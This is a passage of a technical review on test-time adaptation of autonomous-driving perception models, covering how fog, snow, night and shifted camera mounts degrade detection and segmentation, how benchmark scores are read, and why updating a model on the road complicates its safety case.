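# Test-time adaptation of driving perception to weather and camera-pose drift, and the safety case for updating deployed models

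## Driving perception and models that update in use

Test-time adaptation (TTA) changes a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the inputs it receives and without correct answers to learn from. In automated driving, TTA is usually applied to the perception model, the neural network that turns sensor data into objects, distances and drivable surface. Engineers train this network on past recordings, test it and release it. On the road, its accuracy falls in fog, snow and darkness, and when cameras shift on their mounts. TTA is meant to recover some of that accuracy without waiting for the manufacturer's next release, but the network in the car is then no longer exactly the one the manufacturer tested.

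### What a perception model outputs

A perception model for driving usually takes in frames from several cameras at once. Many experiments in this field use *nuScenes*, a public dataset from Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019). It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore from cars that each carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a spinning laser that measures distance). Annotators marked the objects in two frames from every second of recording.

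Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pavement, car or person, to every pixel in a frame. 2D detection draws a rectangle around each object in the image. Neither gives the object's distance, which a vehicle needs in order to brake for it. 3D detection outputs a box in space with a position, size and heading, and the nuScenes detection task also includes the object's velocity and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Many current models use a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the scene from above, which they build by projecting features from all cameras into vehicle coordinates. That projection relies on each camera's extrinsics, the six numbers that give its position and orientation relative to the vehicle.

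A planner uses perception outputs to choose a path. In a modular system, it receives a list of bounding boxes. In an end-to-end system, one network handles both perception and planning, and the planning part uses the perception part's internal features.

Some perception errors affect the driving plan much more than others. As *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out, missing an obstacle in front of a moving car is far more serious than missing one behind it. *EMPERROR* (2024) reports that even minor, plausible detection errors could make a planner trained to imitate human driving behave unsafely. The errors came from a generator that imitates the mistakes of three camera-based 3D detectors.

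Updating a driving model's detector can also change its planned paths, and better detection does not guarantee a better plan. *CodeMerge* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted only the part of an end-to-end model that computes 3D boxes and froze the rest, but the mapping, motion prediction and planning outputs still changed. In simulated snow, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.431 to 0.190. It rose from 0.374 to 0.630 with simulated camera failures and from 0.483 to 0.661 with lost frames, although the detection scores improved in both cases.

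### One adaptation cycle

The source model is the perception model as trained, tested and released, before any update on the road. In use, it receives data that differ from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor changes, environmental variation and drift over time among the causes. The vehicle has to learn from an unlabelled stream, which is the sequence of frames it records, with no correct answers attached.

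The simplest version of the cycle is Tent, a method from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*. A batch of frames comes in. The model makes its predictions, and in a vehicle the planner would act on them. The method then computes a loss from the predictions alone. Tent uses their entropy, a measure of indecision. For a yes-or-no output such as "there is a pedestrian here", a probability of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.67, and a probability of 0.9 one of 0.33. Next comes the parameter change, in the direction that lowers the loss:

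new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

Tent applies this step only to the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, less than 1% of all parameters. The next batch then passes through the changed model, and the cycle repeats for as long as data arrives. The gradient step comes after the prediction, so it can only help later frames. (Tent also re-estimates the layers' averages and variances, and that takes effect at once.)

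This loop does not include a check on whether predictions are correct, so a detector that mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian also lowers its entropy when it assigns higher confidence to that mistake.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds a signal from outside the model's predictions, the car's actual motion. The method reruns the model on the previous frame and measures the distance between the position the planner predicted for the present moment and the position the car has reached. The loss includes the squared distance alongside the entropy. After the optimiser proposes new parameters, the method clips each one to within 0.005 of a slow-moving average of its past values. It keeps the new parameters if they reduce the position error on that previous frame, and otherwise restores the old ones. This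 test checks agreement with the car's own past motion, and Fang and colleagues state that it does not directly evaluate collision safety.

On UniAD, a well-known end-to-end driving model, the whole cycle took 47 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor and changed about 30,000 of 132 million parameters. (The paper puts the average over six models at 0.11% of parameters. Its own parameter counts come to about a tenth of that.)

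How long the changes last is a separate choice. Continual TTA carries its changes forward through a sequence of changing conditions. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) developed this setting in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, with driving as a motivating example. A method called continual may still be tested only over short periods. Fang and colleagues use the term for their framework, but in their nuScenes tests they reset the parameters at the end of each scene, so no update had to last for more than 20 seconds.

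### Practices that resemble TTA

Four other practices also fit a model or a vehicle to new conditions, and the literature does not always keep the names apart.

| Practice | When the change happens | What it needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Before release | Labelled source data and unlabelled data from the new conditions | The network's weights |
| Test-time training | In use, after special preparation in training | An auxiliary task built in during training, then the unlabelled stream | The weights that both tasks share |
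| TTA | In use | The source model and the unlabelled stream | Some or all of the weights |
| Sensor recalibration | In a workshop or in use | Measurements of where the sensors point | The stored extrinsics, not the weights |
| Fleet update | After tests by the manufacturer | Recordings and offline training | The model version in every vehicle |

Domain adaptation requires knowing the target domain in advance. Test-time training doesn't, but it requires control over how the source model is trained. Developers train the network from the start on a second task whose labels they can generate from the image itself, typically predicting how far the image has been rotated, and the network continues training on that task on the road. Test-time adaptation (TTA) in the strict sense works with any released model, however it was trained.

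Recalibration addresses only camera-pose drift and doesn't change the network. If a camera has tilted by a degree, recalibration corrects the stored angle. Test-time adaptation would leave the stored angle wrong and change the network until its loss fell again.

If a vehicle saves difficult frames and uploads them, but the improvement comes only later through a separate offline pipeline, Niu and colleagues count it as training rather than test-time learning. The distinction matters for safety because a fleet update is a single version that testers can examine for as long as they like before anyone drives with it. Vehicles that adapt separately end up with different versions, and each version goes into service within a fraction of a second.

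### How to read the scores

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the usual score for segmentation. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If both label the same 80 pixels as road, and each labels 10 more that the other does not, the score for road is 80/100, or 0.8. If the score for pedestrians is 0.4, the mean of the two classes is 0.6. The mean gives each class equal weight, so pedestrians count as much as road even though they cover few pixels.

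Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for detection. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Benchmarks define a match differently. nuScenes uses the distance on the ground between the predicted and true centres, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages the results over the four limits and ten classes. A pedestrian whom the model places 1.5 metres from the true position therefore counts as found under two of the limits and missed under the other two. Caesar and colleagues preferred distance to box overlap because a small error in position can leave a pedestrian's narrow box with no overlap at all. The four-metre limit is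 generous, however, since the model can place a pedestrian in the lane who is actually on the pavement and still be credited with a match.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors over the matched boxes: position, size, heading, velocity and attribute. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives the formula, in which mAP carries half the weight:

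NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))]

In the snow test of Yang and colleagues, for example, the model had an mAP of 0.097 and errors of 0.80, 0.46, 0.93, 0.66 and 0.43 before adaptation, which gives an NDS of 0.22. After adaptation, the mAP was 0.183, the errors were 0.76, 0.29, 0.60, 0.46 and 0.22, and the NDS was 0.36, a rise of more than 60%. Less than a third of that rise came from mAP. The rest came from more precise measurement of the objects the model did find. With an mAP of 0.183, the adapted model still misses a great many objects.

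Recovery rate is the share of the loss caused by a shift that adaptation wins back:

recovery = (score under shift − score after adaptation) / (score under shift − score in clean conditions)

Fang and colleagues calculate the recovery rate for measures including the average distance between the planned path and the recording car's actual path. For UniAD, that distance was 0.94 metres on clean images, 1.38 under heavy artificial noise and 1.25 after adaptation. Adaptation therefore removed 0.13 of the 0.44 metres that the noise had added, a recovery rate of 29.5%. A negative rate means that adaptation made performance worse.

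The recovery rate is misleading when the shift did little harm. Another of the six models, CoIRL-AD, went from 0.63 metres to 0.65 under noise and back to 0.63, so its recovery rate is 94.8% even though the difference was only two centimetres. Without CoIRL-AD, the average of 36.4% in the paper's abstract would be 24.7%. The tests also use nuScenes, which is a set of recordings, so the planner never controls the car and other road users don't react to its plans.

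### Why adapt on the road, and what else one could do

The case for TTA rests mainly on how quickly driving conditions can change. Wang, Fink and colleagues point out that weather can turn from sun to rain within a single trip, and that light can flood a camera the moment a car leaves a tunnel. No manufacturer can collect and label data beforehand for every combination of weather, light, place and ageing sensor. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues argue that when something new turns up, the model has to keep predicting before anyone can annotate the new data.

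The tunnel is a weaker example than it looks, because an update helps only later frames and one update is seldom enough. In an example with altered brightness from Fang and colleagues, the planned paths improve gradually between the 7th and 15th frames. If these are the annotated frames of nuScenes, which come at two per second, the improvement takes four seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 55 metres. TTA is therefore better suited to lasting conditions, such as an hour of rain, than to sudden ones.

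The most obvious alternative to test-time adaptation is broader training, using more varied recordings, artificially altered images and simulated scenes. On ImageNet-C, a test set of everyday photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for a network trained on adversarial noise and 47.4% for one trained on both adversarial noise and stylised images. However, the network trained on noise did better than Tent on noisy images, which suggests that broader training works better when developers foresee the problem.

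Training in advance on unlabelled data from the new conditions can beat test-time adaptation (TTA) by a wide margin when the shift is hard. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues report a test in which a model trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers. Without adaptation, it got 71.3% of them wrong. Two domain adaptation methods, which trained on unlabelled house numbers in advance, reduced the error to 45.5% and 38.7%. Tent, a TTA method, raised it to 79.8%. Reading digits is very different from perceiving traffic, but TTA is probably also a poor substitute for training data in driving conditions that a manufacturer can expect and record, such as snow in Boston, and is better suited to conditions that nobody expected.

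Adding sensors is another option. Cameras identify objects well but measure distance poorly. Lidar measures position accurately, but its returns are sparse and typically reach only 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, but it locates objects less precisely. Caesar and colleagues stress that the three fail in different ways under difficult conditions, so one can compensate for another. The extra sensors add to the cost of every vehicle, and the network that combines them can also receive data unlike its training data.

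Every automated driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. A vehicle that finds itself outside its ODD can also hand over to a human or pull over. This requires less of the perception model than any other option, but the system must still detect that it has left its ODD, and the vehicle needs a safe place to stop. A taxi service that used this approach would be unreliable in winter.

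Broader training, extra sensors and stopping all have the advantage that the network on the road remains the one the manufacturer tested. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its evidence, such as test results and analyses of possible faults, concerns a particular version of the system under particular conditions. TTA changes the model while the vehicle drives, so test results for the source model apply to the adapted model only if a further argument connects the two.

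## What weather does to a perception model

Fog, rain, snow and darkness can harm a perception model by making objects look unfamiliar or by removing them from the image altogether. A model with different parameters could still recognise an unfamiliar-looking object, but no parameter change can recover one that is missing from the image. Test-time adaptation (TTA) can therefore help only with unfamiliar appearance, and its possible benefit depends on how much of the harm comes from this.

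### How fog, rain, snow and darkness change an image

Fog is made of tiny droplets that scatter light. They weaken the light that travels from an object to the camera, and they also send stray daylight into the lens. The standard formula combines the two effects for each pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness the camera would record in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness the camera actually records. The transmittance t is the share of the object's light that gets through. It falls as the distance d to the object, in metres, or the fog density β increases. By definition, fog cuts visibility to less than 1 km (*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, 2019). *SynFog* (2024), a set of simulated foggy driving images, uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 for visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres.

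Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat is standing right in front of a wall in the densest of these fogs, β = 0.02. On the camera's 0 to 255 scale, the coat's brightness is 40 in clear air, the wall's is 100 and the fog's is 200. At 20 metres, t is exp(−0.4), or 0.67, so the coat appears at 93 and the wall at 133, and the difference between them shrinks from 60 to 40. At 100 metres, t is exp(−2), or 0.14, so the coat appears at 178 and the wall at 186, a difference of 8. Because contrast shrinks by the factor t, a single frame can look almost normal near the bonnet and nearly blank further up the road.

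Rain leaves streaks across the image and makes the road reflect headlights and buildings. Falling snow hides objects, and settled snow covers markings and kerbs and makes road and pavement the same colour. In darkness, the camera has to expose for longer, which blurs moving objects, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. Headlights saturate parts of the image, while unlit surfaces are hard to tell apart.

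These effects differ by class. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) trained a separate segmentation network for each of the four conditions. Road and pavement scored lowest in snow. Buildings, vegetation, traffic signs and sky were harder at night. People, riders and bicycles scored lowest in fog, probably because small, distant objects cover few pixels and fog also reduces their contrast.

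### Altered appearance and lost evidence

The fog formula gives an idea of where altered appearance ends and lost evidence begins. A system that knew t and A could solve the formula for J:

J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t

In the example, this would return the coat to 40 and the wall to 100. But dividing by t also magnifies camera noise and rounding errors by a factor of 1.5 at 20 metres and 7.4 at 100 metres. Beyond about 205 metres, coat and wall differ by less than one step on the camera's scale, so the pedestrian is effectively undetectable in the image. The same limit applies to a neural network, even though it does not solve this equation, because new parameters change how the network turns pixels into predictions but add no information to the pixels.

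Whether adaptation can help a model detect a car in dense fog depends on the car's distance. Suppose visibility is 50 metres (a β of 0.06) and the car differs from its background by 60 steps in clear air. At 20 metres, 18 steps remain. A model trained on sunny streets may well miss the car, but a better-adapted one could find it. At 100 metres, only 0.15 of a step remains, so the car's body can't be seen, though its lights would be visible from farther away than its body. The sensible response is to drive slowly enough not to need to see that far.

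Paint completely covered by snow sends no light to the camera, so the image contains no direct evidence of the lane marking. A model can still learn to infer the lane from kerbs, tyre tracks and other cars, but this goes wrong when the tracks wander out of the lane. Partial cover can leave some of the paint visible. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) describes test-track trials of five commercial cars with driver assistance in 2018 and 2019, in which one car lost the lane line under a very small amount of snow. Some of the paint may still have been visible, in which case a better model could have found the line.

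A droplet on the lens is the hardest of these cases to classify. A thin one bends and blurs light in a way a model could learn to cope with, while a thick or dirty one blocks the view. Either way, the droplet stays in one place in the image while the scene moves past, so the hidden cyclist may have been visible half a second earlier, or may be visible to a neighbouring camera. The droplet may also run off before several rounds of adaptation have any effect. Ice is simpler, because all five cars in the track tests failed to work properly after testers put ice on the sensors.

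Sakaridis and colleagues' annotation procedure roughly measures how common lost evidence is. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty from the bad-weather image, which was about 85% of the pixels. They then labelled half of the remaining 15% using a clear-weather image of the same place and the video around the frame. The other half stayed unlabelled, but this second pass was limited to 20 minutes per image, and more time might have settled some of it.

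Networks are poor at telling which pixels show content that can't be identified from the image alone. Sakaridis and colleagues devised a score that rewards low confidence where annotators could not identify the content this way. A network trained on night images scored 59.1 out of 100 with its own confidence values, and 59.2 when the researchers set its confidence to 100% everywhere. It scored 67.1 when they gave it the annotators' record of the unidentifiable pixels. This is a problem for methods like Tent, which can make a model more confident about a hidden area even though what the camera can observe limits what an update can correct.

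### What each test bed can show

Researchers test models in bad weather with artificially altered images, real recordings and simulators.

Cityscapes-C applies 15 artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to Cityscapes, a set of street images recorded in good daytime conditions. Four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the others are kinds of noise, blur and digital damage. The advantage is control, since the street, the camera and the labels stay the same and only the corruption changes. Corrupted versions of nuScenes with graded severity offer the same control, and can also imitate a dead camera or lost frames. The snow test of Yang and colleagues is an example.

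The labels come from the original clear images, so they include objects that the corruption has made invisible. A model loses points for missing a pedestrian who is no longer visible, and the score does not separate this from failing to recognise one who is still visible.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares many segmentation networks' scores on Cityscapes-C, at the middle severity level, with their scores in real bad weather. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

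| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, which is fair for the average and for snow, but not for fog or night. Scores in artificial fog have a correlation of 0.349 with scores in real fog, so they account for only about 12% of the variation. Overlaying a picture of frost on the image predicted the real-fog scores better. This is probably partly because the usual fog corruption applies a cloudy pattern regardless of distance, whereas the effect of real fog increases with distance, as the formula above describes. The brightness corruption is an even stranger substitute for night, since it makes images lighter.

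Even the high correlation for snow shows only that unadapted networks rank similarly on artificial and real snow. It does not show that artificial snow lowers a network's score by as many points as real snow, or that an adaptation method that works on one will work on the other.

Foggy Cityscapes handles fog better because it applies the formula with an estimated distance for every pixel. According to *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which introduced the dataset, each of its five versions has one constant β, so the fog is equally dense throughout the scene, whereas real fog varies in density. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) also points out that errors in the distance estimates leave visible artefacts in the fog. A model that adapts to Foggy Cityscapes may partly be adapting to these artefacts.

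The usual test for real weather is ACDC, a dataset by Sakaridis and colleagues. It contains 4,006 labelled images from Switzerland, split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with a clear-weather image of roughly the same spot. Because Swiss streets resemble those in Cityscapes, a drop in score between the two datasets is mostly due to the conditions. But ACDC has gaps that matter for TTA. Its labelled images are single frames taken well apart, so they do not form a continuous stream. Each recording covers only one condition, so there are no rainy nights, and the team kept only the stretches where that condition was intense. The labels are for segmentation and include no 3D boxes. The camera sat behind the windscreen in rain, so the dataset is a poor test of droplets on an exposed lens.

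A simulator can supply the gradual change that ACDC lacks. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) uses the driving simulator CARLA to generate 4,250 sequences with fixed conditions and 600 in which conditions change as the car drives, from day to night or from clear skies to cloud, rain or fog, and back again. The longest run for half an hour or more, far longer than a nuScenes scene. Researchers can therefore test whether an adapted model still works when the weather clears, and whether it adapts quickly enough when conditions change fast. Every frame has exact labels, but the rain is only as realistic as the simulator's graphics. Sun and colleagues found that models lost accuracy in a similar pattern on SHIFT and on BDD100K, a large set of real recordings. This supports the broad pattern but not the size of any particular loss.

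### How much unadapted models lose

Newer work suggests that altered appearance alone considerably worsens planning, and that a better source model avoids most of the loss. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to repaint real driving scenes in ten styles while keeping the road and the objects in place. The styles include heavy rain, heavy snow and dusk, but also a vintage photograph and a toy-like look. Planned paths are scored out of 100 on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. With repainted images, the scores of three planners fell from 84.5 to 76.0, 87.3 to 80.4 and 87.9 to 82.9.

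The team then replaced the image-processing part of each planner with DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, and kept its weights frozen while training the rest. The losses shrank to less than one point each, although none of the planners had trained on repainted images. With a smaller version of DINOv3, the score fell from 86.4 to 84.5 when its weights were frozen, and to 79.9 when the team trained them on ordinary driving images along with the planner. So further training had made the network less robust to changes in appearance. The training took place before release and used labels, so this is not a test of TTA, but it shows that a robust source model leaves less for TTA to repair. The experiment keeps the scene's content intact by design, so it does not test the effect of lost evidence.

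Results for detection in artificial fog are similar. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested RF-DETR, a recent detector that also builds on a general-purpose vision network. Trained on clear images only, the detector had an mAP of 56.1 out of 100 on Foggy Cityscapes, only 4.7 points below the 60.8 it reached when trained on labelled foggy images. The paper's adaptation method recovered 1.5 of those points, bringing the score to 57.6.

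Lidar also performs worse in bad weather, which slightly weakens the case for extra sensors. Rain, snow and fog scatter the laser beam, so some measurements are lost. Cheong and An (2025), in *Source-Only Cross-Weather LiDAR via Geometry-Aware Point Drop*, report an mIoU of 24.4 out of 100 for a lidar model trained on ordinary recordings and tested in bad weather, compared with 54.7 for a model trained with labelled bad-weather data. For pedestrians, the two scores were 10.3 and 69.6. The recordings differ in more than weather, so weather does not account for the whole gap.

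The most detailed results by condition are for older networks. The ACDC figures below are for DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained either on Cityscapes or on labelled images of the condition being tested. The SHIFT figures are for a segmentation network and a detector trained only in clear simulated weather. The segmentation columns give mIoU and the detection column mAP, all out of 100.

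| Condition | ACDC, trained in clear weather | ACDC, trained on the condition | SHIFT, segmentation | SHIFT, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | – | – | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 73.5 | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 70.5 | – | – |
| Night | 25.0 | 59.2 | 42.8 | 15.4 |

Night was the worst condition for the unadapted networks in all three tests. The order of the other conditions depends on the task. In SHIFT, rain lowered the segmentation score by 29 points and the detection score by fewer than 6, whereas fog lowered the segmentation score by a quarter and the detection score by more than half. The loss on one task is therefore a poor guide to the loss on another. Averages over classes hide even more variation. In real snow, DeepLabv3+ trained in clear weather still scored 82.7 for cars but only 25.1 for people. After training on snowy images,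 it scored 78.2 for people, so most of the pedestrians were visible in the images despite the snow.

HRNet, another network from the same study, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC, a loss of 45 points. Training on ACDC's labelled images raised its ACDC score to 75.0, recovering 88% of the loss. At night, the same training recovered about three quarters of the loss. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker, 2025) trained one network design separately on each dataset and got 61.5 on Cityscapes and 59.5 on ACDC, so bad weather is not much harder for a network trained on it. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from altered appearance rather than lost evidence. Both comparisons understate lost evidence, however, because the test excludes the 7.5% of pixels that the annotators could not identify.

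The recovery in these experiments came from labelled images, which a car on the road doesn't have. Sakaridis and colleagues also tried eight domain adaptation methods, which trained on unlabelled ACDC images before the test. An older network scored 38.0 without adaptation. Six of the eight methods lowered that score, and the best raised it to 45.7. Training on 100 labelled images gave 47.1, and training on all 1,600 gave 55.3. The methods had done well at adapting from computer-generated streets to real ones, but their ranking on that task did little to predict which would work in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

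## What a shifted camera does to a perception model

When a camera shifts on its mount, the perception model puts pedestrians in the wrong place, even if the image is sharp and well lit and every pedestrian is easy to recognise. The model relies on the stored extrinsics, which no longer match the camera's actual pose. Camera-pose drift is the growth of this mismatch over time.

### From the image to the map

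Three of the six extrinsics are distances: how far forward, how far to the side and how high the camera sits on the vehicle. The other three are angles. Pitch tilts the camera up or down, yaw turns it left or right, and roll rotates it around its viewing direction. A separate set of numbers, the intrinsics, describes the camera itself, mainly its focal length and the centre of its image. Together they determine which pixel shows a given point in the world:

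depth × (u, v, 1) = K × (R × X + t)

X is the point's position in vehicle coordinates. R and t come from the extrinsics and convert that position into camera coordinates. K holds the intrinsics, and u and v are the pixel's column and row.

For each cell of its BEV map, BEVFormer, a widely used camera-based detector, takes points at several heights, calculates which pixels should show them, and reads the image features around those pixels. If the extrinsics are wrong, the cell for 50 metres ahead receives features from a different stretch of road. BEVFormer searches a small area around each pixel, but Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *NCGR* that wrong extrinsics put the centre of that search in the wrong place. Other detectors estimate a depth for each pixel and use the same six extrinsic parameters to project the pixel into the map.

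### How half a degree becomes twenty metres

Suppose a level camera looks forward from 1.5 metres above a flat road. A point on the road 50 metres ahead lies 1.72° below the horizon, since the tangent of 1.72° is 1.5/50. Software that knows the angle can recover the distance:

distance = camera height / tan(angle below the horizon)

If the camera tips down by half a degree while the stored pitch stays the same, the point moves up in the image and appears to be only 1.22° below the horizon, which the formula converts to 70.5 metres. If the camera tips up by half a degree instead, the angle becomes 2.22° and the estimated distance 38.7 metres. The error caused by the same half-degree is small close to the car and grows with distance.

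| True distance | Apparent distance, camera tipped up 0.5° | Apparent distance, camera tipped down 0.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9.4 m | 10.6 m |
| 20 m | 17.9 m | 22.6 m |
| 50 m | 38.7 m | 70.5 m |
| 100 m | 63.2 m | 239 m |

For small pitch errors, the misplacement grows with the square of the distance and halves if the camera is twice as high. Yaw errors displace objects less. A yaw error of 1° moves a point at 50 metres sideways by 0.87 metres, a quarter of a typical lane's width, and the displacement grows only in proportion to distance. Under the nuScenes rules, a car misplaced by 0.87 metres still counts as found at three of the four distance limits, while one misplaced by 11 or 20 metres counts as missed at all four.

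Sideways errors in the camera's position matter mostly at close range, because moving the camera 10 centimetres to the side shifts everything it sees by the same 10 centimetres. Lowering the camera by 10 centimetres makes every estimated distance on the road 7% too long, so 50 metres becomes 53.6.

A constant tilt also distorts speed estimates. With the camera tipped down by half a degree, a parked car 50 metres away appears to be 70.5 metres away. After the vehicle has driven 10 metres, the parked car appears to be 52.1 metres away, so it seems to have come 18.4 metres closer rather than 10. If the vehicle were travelling at 50 km/h, the software would calculate that the parked car was driving towards it at about 42 km/h.

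These figures apply to a model that gets all its distance information from the ground. Real detectors also use cues such as the apparent size of an object, which a small tilt hardly changes, so their errors are probably smaller. The arithmetic is more useful for identifying which errors matter, and where, than for predicting the errors of any particular model.

### What moves a camera

*RECO* (Du, He and Lu, 2026) distinguishes lasting drift from temporary jitter. It attributes drift to thermal expansion, structural deformation and remounting, and jitter to disturbances such as vibration from heavy vehicles, after which the camera returns to its original pose. The paper studies roadside cameras, but heat, vibration and remounting also affect cameras on cars, as do minor collisions and windscreen replacements.

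A slip of less than half a millimetre at one edge of a 5-centimetre-wide bracket is enough to turn the camera mounted on it by half a degree.

Heavy luggage tilts the whole body of the car, and the camera tilts with it. The camera keeps its position relative to the vehicle, but the road is no longer where the projection assumes. On a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, if the rear sinks by 2.5 centimetres, the nose tilts up by about half a degree. The point at 50 metres then appears at 39 metres, even though all six stored numbers are correct. Hard braking tilts the nose down for a second or two, which has the opposite effect.

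A manufacturer may also install the same model in a van or a truck. The new mounting position is known exactly, so the extrinsics are correct from the start. But the camera's view differs from the training images, which were taken at a different height.

How much a camera shift matters in practice depends on how far cameras on real vehicles move, which the experiments below don't measure. The researchers chose the size of the error, so the results show how sensitive detectors are to a given shift, but not how much accuracy a car typically loses in service.

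### Wrong numbers, unchanged images

Researchers usually test for camera shift by altering a dataset's stored extrinsics and leaving its images unchanged. *Multi-Camera Calibration Free BEV Representation for 3D Object Detection* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) added several levels of random noise to the extrinsics in nuScenes. BEVFormer's NDS fell by between 0.006 and 0.068. The NDS of PETR, which uses the camera parameters to attach 3D positions to image features, fell by between 0.047 and 0.076.

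Their own detector, CFT, lost no accuracy because it never uses the extrinsics. It learns from its training data which parts of the images correspond to which parts of the map. When the extrinsics were accurate, CFT nearly matched BEVFormer's NDS (0.445 against 0.448), but its mAP was lower (0.335 against 0.375).

The test gives little evidence of how CFT would cope with drift. When a real camera tips, the image changes and the stored calibration stays the same. Which of the two changes hardly matters for BEVFormer, because the harm comes from the mismatch between them. It matters a lot for CFT, which ignores calibration. Wrong calibration data can't affect CFT, but a tipped camera moves every object in the image, and CFT would presumably go on applying the correspondence it learned for the old camera position.

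Pan and colleagues tested newer designs, giving each camera a different error. Each error combined rotations about three axes with a displacement of up to 10 centimetres along each axis. In the dynamic version of the test, they drew new errors for every annotated frame, which resembles severe jitter. In the static version, they kept every error at its maximum size, which resembles a camera that has drifted and stayed in its new position.

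The test compared BEVFormer, CAPE and the team's own NCGR. CAPE describes positions relative to each camera, so it depends less on exact extrinsics. NCGR is BEVFormer with an extra module that shifts the points where the network reads the image. The table gives the NDS with errors in every camera except the front one.

| Rotation error about each axis | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR |
|---|---|---|---|
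| None | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.520 |
| Up to 3°, changing every frame | 0.472 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| 3°, fixed | 0.418 | 0.457 | 0.436 |
| Up to 15°, changing every frame | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.397 |
| 15°, fixed | 0.241 | 0.287 | 0.337 |

The paper's main result is for changing errors of up to 15°, where NCGR is far ahead. A camera would turn by 15° only if one edge of that 5-centimetre bracket slipped by 13 millimetres, which seems more like collision damage than drift. At 3°, still a large error, CAPE scored highest, mainly because it was the better detector to begin with. Fixed errors of 3° lowered CAPE's score by 0.086 and NCGR's by 0.084, so the added module gave almost no advantage over CAPE at that level.

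Fixed camera-pose errors look more harmful than changing ones, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the fixed errors were always at full size. The two also do different kinds of damage. At 3°, BEVFormer's average position error for the objects it found was 0.99 metres with fixed errors and 0.78 with changing ones, but its velocity error was higher with changing errors, at 0.46 metres per second compared with 0.42. An object whose estimated position jumps between frames appears to move, so changing errors affect velocity more than their size would suggest.

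Much of NCGR's advantage probably comes from its training. Pan and colleagues trained it on random errors of up to 15°, whereas BEVFormer and CAPE kept their standard training. When they switched off the correction module in the trained network, its NDS in the 15° test with changing errors was 0.343, compared with BEVFormer's 0.280, so more than half of the gain remained. This split is only approximate, because switching a module off is not the same as training without it. The correction was also small: in the one layer where it clearly helped, the average distance between the image locations the network read and the correct ones fell from 255 pixels to 244.

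Training on jitter does not necessarily prepare a model for drift. Du and colleagues trained several roadside detectors with random errors that averaged zero, then tested them with a constant offset added. With no yaw offset, the detector BEVHeight had an average precision for cars of 67.6 out of 100. It scored 56.8 and 51.4 with an offset of 1 in either direction, and 18.0 and 10.3 with an offset of 2. RECO, the team's own method, stayed at about 70 with an offset of 1 and fell to 49.3 and 44.4 with an offset of 2. Only the broad pattern is reliable, because the paper does not give the unit of the offsets and some baseline scores differ between its tables.

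These losses would not be the same size on cars, because roadside cameras usually sit much higher. For a camera 6 metres up, a pitch error of half a degree makes a point 50 metres away appear to be 46.6 or 54.0 metres away, a far smaller error than the same pitch error causes on a car.

### When the camera really moves

Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator in *CHARM3R* to move the camera itself, so the images changed as they would in reality. They trained detectors on images from the height of a car's camera and tested them with the camera up to 0.70 metres lower, as on a small robot, and up to 0.76 metres higher, as on a truck. The scores below are average precision out of 100 for GUP Net, a detector that works from a single image. A predicted 3D box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box (the shared volume divided by the combined volume) was at least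 0.7.

| Version of GUP Net | Camera 0.70 m lower | Car height | Camera 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at car height | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
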